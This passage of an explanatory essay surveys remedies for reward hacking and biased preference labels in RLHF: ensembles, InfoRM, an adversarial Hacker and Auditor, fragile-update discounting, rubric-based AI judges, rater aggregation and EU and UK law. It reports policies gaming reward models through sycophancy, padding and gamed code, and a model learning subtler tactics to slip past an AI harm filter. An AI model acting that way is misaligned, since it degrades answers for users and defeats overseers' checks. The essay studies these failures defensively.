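If the tests point to the preference labels, the auditor still has to find out why raters chose as they did. That requires a record of each comparison that includes the two answers, the model that wrote them, the rater, the date and the version of the guidelines used. If the brand's win rate rose from 50% to 55% among raters who received a new guideline, but stayed at 50% among those still using the old one, the guideline would be the likely cause. If both groups had favoured the brand all along, a shared taste would be more likely. The company could confirm the effect on the model by training two copies from the same starting point, one on the suspect labels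 and one on labels collected under the old guideline.

Even that experiment would not reveal why the company changed the guideline. To find out, an auditor would need the drafts and messages in which the company decided on the change, and the results its managers were looking at when they approved it.

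## What reduces reward hacking, and what would protect the labels?

Most published remedies for reward hacking reduce the influence of scores that seem unreliable. This can stop a policy from exploiting errors in its reward model, but it does little about biased labels, because a reward model that has accurately learned their bias gives scores that seem reliable. Protecting the labels depends more on who picks the raters, who writes their instructions and who can inspect the results.

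### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score each answer together. For *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, researchers trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They tried three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k:

mean: (1/k) Σ Rᵢ

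worst case: min Rᵢ

uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ · variance

Suppose the five models score a careful answer about the laptop at 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and an answer that is all headings at 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 3.0. The headings answer has the higher mean, 0.8 to 0.7, because one model's error outweighs the other four scores. The careful answer scores higher under the worst case, 0.6 to 0.1, and under uncertainty weighting with λ = 0.5, 0.70 to 0.19.

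The researchers used the gold-model set-up and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. In best-of-N sampling, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. Final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty, of weight 0.01, to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

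*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three rules from one formula, −β log E[exp(−R/β)], where E is the average over the ensemble. The result approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β nears zero. Uncertainty weighting approximates this formula with λ = 1/(2β), but it can give scores that are much too low. At β = 0.1, the full formula gives the headings 0.22, while the approximation gives −5.3, far below the score from any of the five models.

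Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human preferences and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. Reward models of the same size predicted held-out comparisons about equally well. But when two from different pretrained models scored the same 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time. On a summarisation task, best-of-N sampling beat the starting model 90% of the time with an ensemble of reward models from different pretrained models, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretrained model, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

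Even the members of the varied ensemble shared some errors. In a dialogue dataset, lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so raters showed no preference for them. After the policy was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers contained lists. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, but the policy's summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully near their training examples but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from them.

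Pretraining several language models is too expensive for most developers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes a cheaper ensemble, one network with three scoring layers, and reports that it also reduces overoptimisation. According to the literature review in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles whose members differ in small sets of added weights resist hacking better than those whose members differ only in the scoring layer. But both designs share one pretrained network, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles are less varied. Using smaller reward models to save money is also risky. When Ono and colleagues used three small ones to keep the total size the same, their smallest policy's summaries beat human-written ones only 6% of the time, compared with 16% before training and 21% with a single reward model.

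### Compressing what the reward model sees

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each answer into a representation S before scoring it. Training aims to

maximise I(S; label) − η · I(S; answer)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and η sets the strength of the compression. The first term keeps whatever helps predict the raters' choices, and the second discards the rest. If headings barely help predict those choices, strong compression removes them.

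The compressed representation also helps to detect hacking. Miao and colleagues found that hacked answers lie unusually far from the starting model's answers in this representation. They penalise that distance, which restricts the policy less than a KL penalty on every token. They also use a statistical test to count outliers among the answers, so a developer can stop training when the number rises. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, InfoRM produced better policies than an ordinary reward model, and the distance penalty improved them further.

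This approach requires a new reward model and loses some useful information. Quality also fell when Hahm and colleagues used InfoRM against the planted word "AI".

### Training an attacker and an auditor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A second network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor catches it, so each has to improve against the other. The researchers then train an ordinary policy on the gated reward

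R · A^γ

With γ = 2, an answer with an A of 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one with an A of 0.21 keeps 4%. Those A values were the Auditor's average estimates for 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, whose ordinary scores were almost the same (0.91 and 0.89). The multiplication works only if the scores are positive, and Bradley-Terry leaves the zero point arbitrary, so a developer has to fix a scale first.

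The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Length in tokens | Gamed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| With an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| With InfoRM (2024 version) | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% |
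| With an Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor removed nearly all the sycophancy that training had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness, while the three competing methods each reduced helpfulness by at least nine points. But Beigi and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the gaps might narrow if each method's own developers tuned it. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was also fairly good at detecting padded answers, but only slightly better than chance at detecting gamed code. The method requires access to the reward model's internals, an extra round of adversarial training and several settings that need tuning.

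### Discounting fragile updates

Ono and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change how the policy learns from it. To find advantages that may have the wrong sign, they measure how far the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

In this formula, A is the answer's advantage, h is the list of numbers that represents the answer in the last layer, and h̄ is the average of h over the group of answers. The method multiplies each answer's contribution to the update by 1 − ε/Δ. If ε is 0.1, an answer with a Δ of 0.5 keeps 80% of its influence. An answer with a Δ of 0.05 gets a weight of −1, which reverses its effect.

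With this method, the smallest policy's summaries beat human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% after ordinary training, and training steps took no longer. With a somewhat larger policy from another model family, the method did no better than ordinary training (66% and 67%). It helped most when comparisons were scarce. It still needed a KL penalty, because the gold score collapsed when the penalty's weight was only 0.001. The researchers chose every method's settings using the gold model's judgments, which developers working with real people don't have.

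### Why a well-learned bias survives

In the earlier brand example, an ensemble can't remove the 0.20 bonus, because every member learns it from the same labels, so even the lowest score includes it.

InfoRM discards features that don't predict the labels, but a brand mention does predict them, though weakly. Knowing which answer names the brand provides only about 0.007 of the 1 bit of information in a rater's choice. Strong compression might therefore remove the brand feature, along with any aspect of real quality that predicts choices equally weakly. The method can't separate good reasons for a choice from bad ones because it ranks features by how well they predict what raters chose.

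The brand can even count as a dependable signal under Ono and colleagues' measure. If w is the last layer's weight vector, the advantage A equals w · (h − h̄), so Δ is the length of w multiplied by the absolute cosine of the angle between w and h − h̄. Δ is therefore high when an answer differs from the others in the way the reward model has learned to reward.

The Auditor's genuine examples are the answers that raters preferred. It learns to flag answers that score higher than these, especially if they differ from the rejected answer in a different way than the preferred answer did. If raters favoured the brand, an answer that names it differs from the rejected answer in the expected way. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the preference data may need other remedies.

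Their success against sycophancy is consistent with this. Sharma and colleagues found that raters' choices mildly rewarded agreement, but Beigi and colleagues checked the genuine examples against independent measures for each task, which added information that the labels lacked. Someone can look up the answer to a factual question, but not the answer to whether a user should keep an old laptop.

### Separate ratings for separate qualities

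A developer can ask raters for several scores instead of one overall choice, as NVIDIA did for correctness and helpfulness in its HelpSteer data. If answers that name a brand win more often overall but score the same as other answers on accuracy, clarity and fit with the user's needs, the developer has found a preference that none of those qualities explains. This method fails if raters who like the brand give answers that name it higher marks for everything.

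Someone also has to combine the scores, and a small change in the weights can decide the result. If an answer that suggests more memory gets 4 for accuracy, 5 for fit and 3 for concreteness, and one that recommends a new laptop gets 4, 3 and 5, they tie at 12 with equal weights. With the same ratings, raising the weight on concreteness by a tenth puts the new laptop ahead, 12.5 to 12.3.

### Written rubrics and AI judges

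A developer can also write its criteria as a rubric or "constitution" and have a language model apply them. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as constitutional AI and used it mainly to judge whether answers were harmful. Outsiders can read the criteria if the developer publishes them. The developer can also test the effect of a sentence by deleting it and having the model label the same answers again, which would cost far more with human raters.

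Rubrics move control over the labels to whoever writes them. They can also make a bias stronger, because there are no indifferent raters to dilute an AI judge's choices. If a judge follows an instruction to favour product suggestions in 90% of the pairs where it applies, the reward model learns a bonus of ln 9, or about 2.2. At β = 1, such suggestions would go from 10% of answers to 50%. The biased tenth of raters raised the brand's share only to 12% at the same β.

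A neutral rubric doesn't guarantee neutral labels either. The commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges chose flattery much more often than people did. AI checks can also teach a model to avoid detection. When Williams and colleagues used an AI filter to remove openly harmful conversations, the model learned subtler tactics. A developer would still need people to review a sample of the judge's decisions, preferably people who weren't trained on the same rubric.

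### More independent raters

A company could have a second vendor recruit another group of raters and have someone outside the company write their instructions. If one group then chose the brand 55% of the time and the other 50%, about 1,560 comparisons from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company could then investigate the cause, since the difference alone would not show which group was right.

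Hiring raters from more varied backgrounds helps when the bias comes from one group's tastes, but much less when it comes from the guideline, because raters who follow the same instruction will be biased in the same direction whatever their background.

Some raters may also exaggerate their liking for a brand, for instance because its maker pays them. Suppose a developer fits a separate reward model to each of ten raters. Nine of these models give the brand no bonus, and the tenth gives it 2.0. The mean bonus is 0.20, but the median is zero. The tenth rater can't raise the median by exaggerating more.

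In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Buening, Gan and colleagues show that a single rater who strategically misreports preferences can pull existing methods arbitrarily far from what would serve the raters as a group. Their algorithm uses a cautious median of the raters' estimated preferences, so raters gain little by misreporting. But they prove that any method that fully removes the incentive to misreport must, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of raters. Their algorithm avoids most of that loss when there are many raters and the data covers the relevant answers well.

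Using the median to protect against manipulation can also exclude legitimate minority needs. If three of the ten raters use a screen reader and badly need laptops that work with one, their ratings affect the median as little as the paid promoter's do.

These rules protect a company from its raters, but they don't protect users when the company itself steers the ratings. If its guideline moves six of the ten raters towards the brand, the median moves too.

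### Publishing guidelines and reward signals

Outsiders can't tell which of these safeguards a company uses unless it discloses them. Published guidelines would show what the company asks raters to reward. They would need to include the sample answers and the replies to raters' questions, because those mostly determine how raters apply a broad principle such as "be helpful".

A log of reward signals would list each signal used in training, its weight, and the date and reason for every change. A public log would have shown in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun training on users' thumbs ratings, so nobody would have had to infer it from ChatGPT's behaviour. The log should also cover the measures used to choose between candidate models.

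Companies have some good reasons to keep these records private. Rivals could copy them, and people could use them to manipulate the ratings. Having an outside auditor review the records under a confidentiality agreement would avoid most of that risk, but the audit would only work if the company didn't choose which records the auditor saw.

### What EU and UK law requires

EU and UK advertising rules mainly concern payment. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans companies from hiding paid advertisements, or payments for a higher ranking, in search results. It also bans sellers from paying for editorial content without making this clear. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 similarly bans undisclosed paid editorial content, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. OpenAI would have to disclose a laptop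 maker's payment for a recommendation inside an answer, but there would be no payment to disclose if ChatGPT leaned towards new laptops because of its raters' preferences.

Both laws also contain broader rules that don't depend on payment. A company may not hide a commercial purpose or make false claims about its product if this is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't. These rules could apply to a company that knowingly trained its model to encourage purchases while promising neutral advice. They would be harder to apply if the model drifted that way gradually without anyone intending it, and a regulator would first have to show that the model's answers counted as a commercial practice.

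The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Persuading someone to buy a laptop a year too early would probably not count as significant harm, but steering people in debt towards payday loans might.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, may reach further. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in this category (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission called it a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts and can also search the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026). OpenAI had reported about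 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026), it must assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo a yearly outside audit, give data to the authorities and vetted researchers, and keep a public archive of its ads. If it uses a recommender system, it must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. Breaking the rules can cost up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026), warns that these duties do not fit neatly with those in the AI Act.

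The ad archive won't reveal a preference learned in training, because the Digital Services Act defines an advertisement as something a service shows in return for payment. The risk assessment isn't limited to paid content. It has to cover the design of a service's algorithms and risks to fundamental rights, which under the Act include a high level of consumer protection. A tendency to recommend unnecessary purchases to millions of people could plausibly count as such a risk.

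So none of these disclosure rules clearly covers a bias that came from the labels when no one paid for a particular answer, but OpenAI may have a duty in the EU to look for such a bias from January 2027. OpenAI writes the first assessment itself, and could conclude that the risk is small. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which would leave it unclear whether they apply when the model recommends a laptop without searching the web. The Commission can examine the systems behind the service, and vetted researchers can request data on systemic risks, but it is not yet clear whether either power extends to rater guidelines and preference data.
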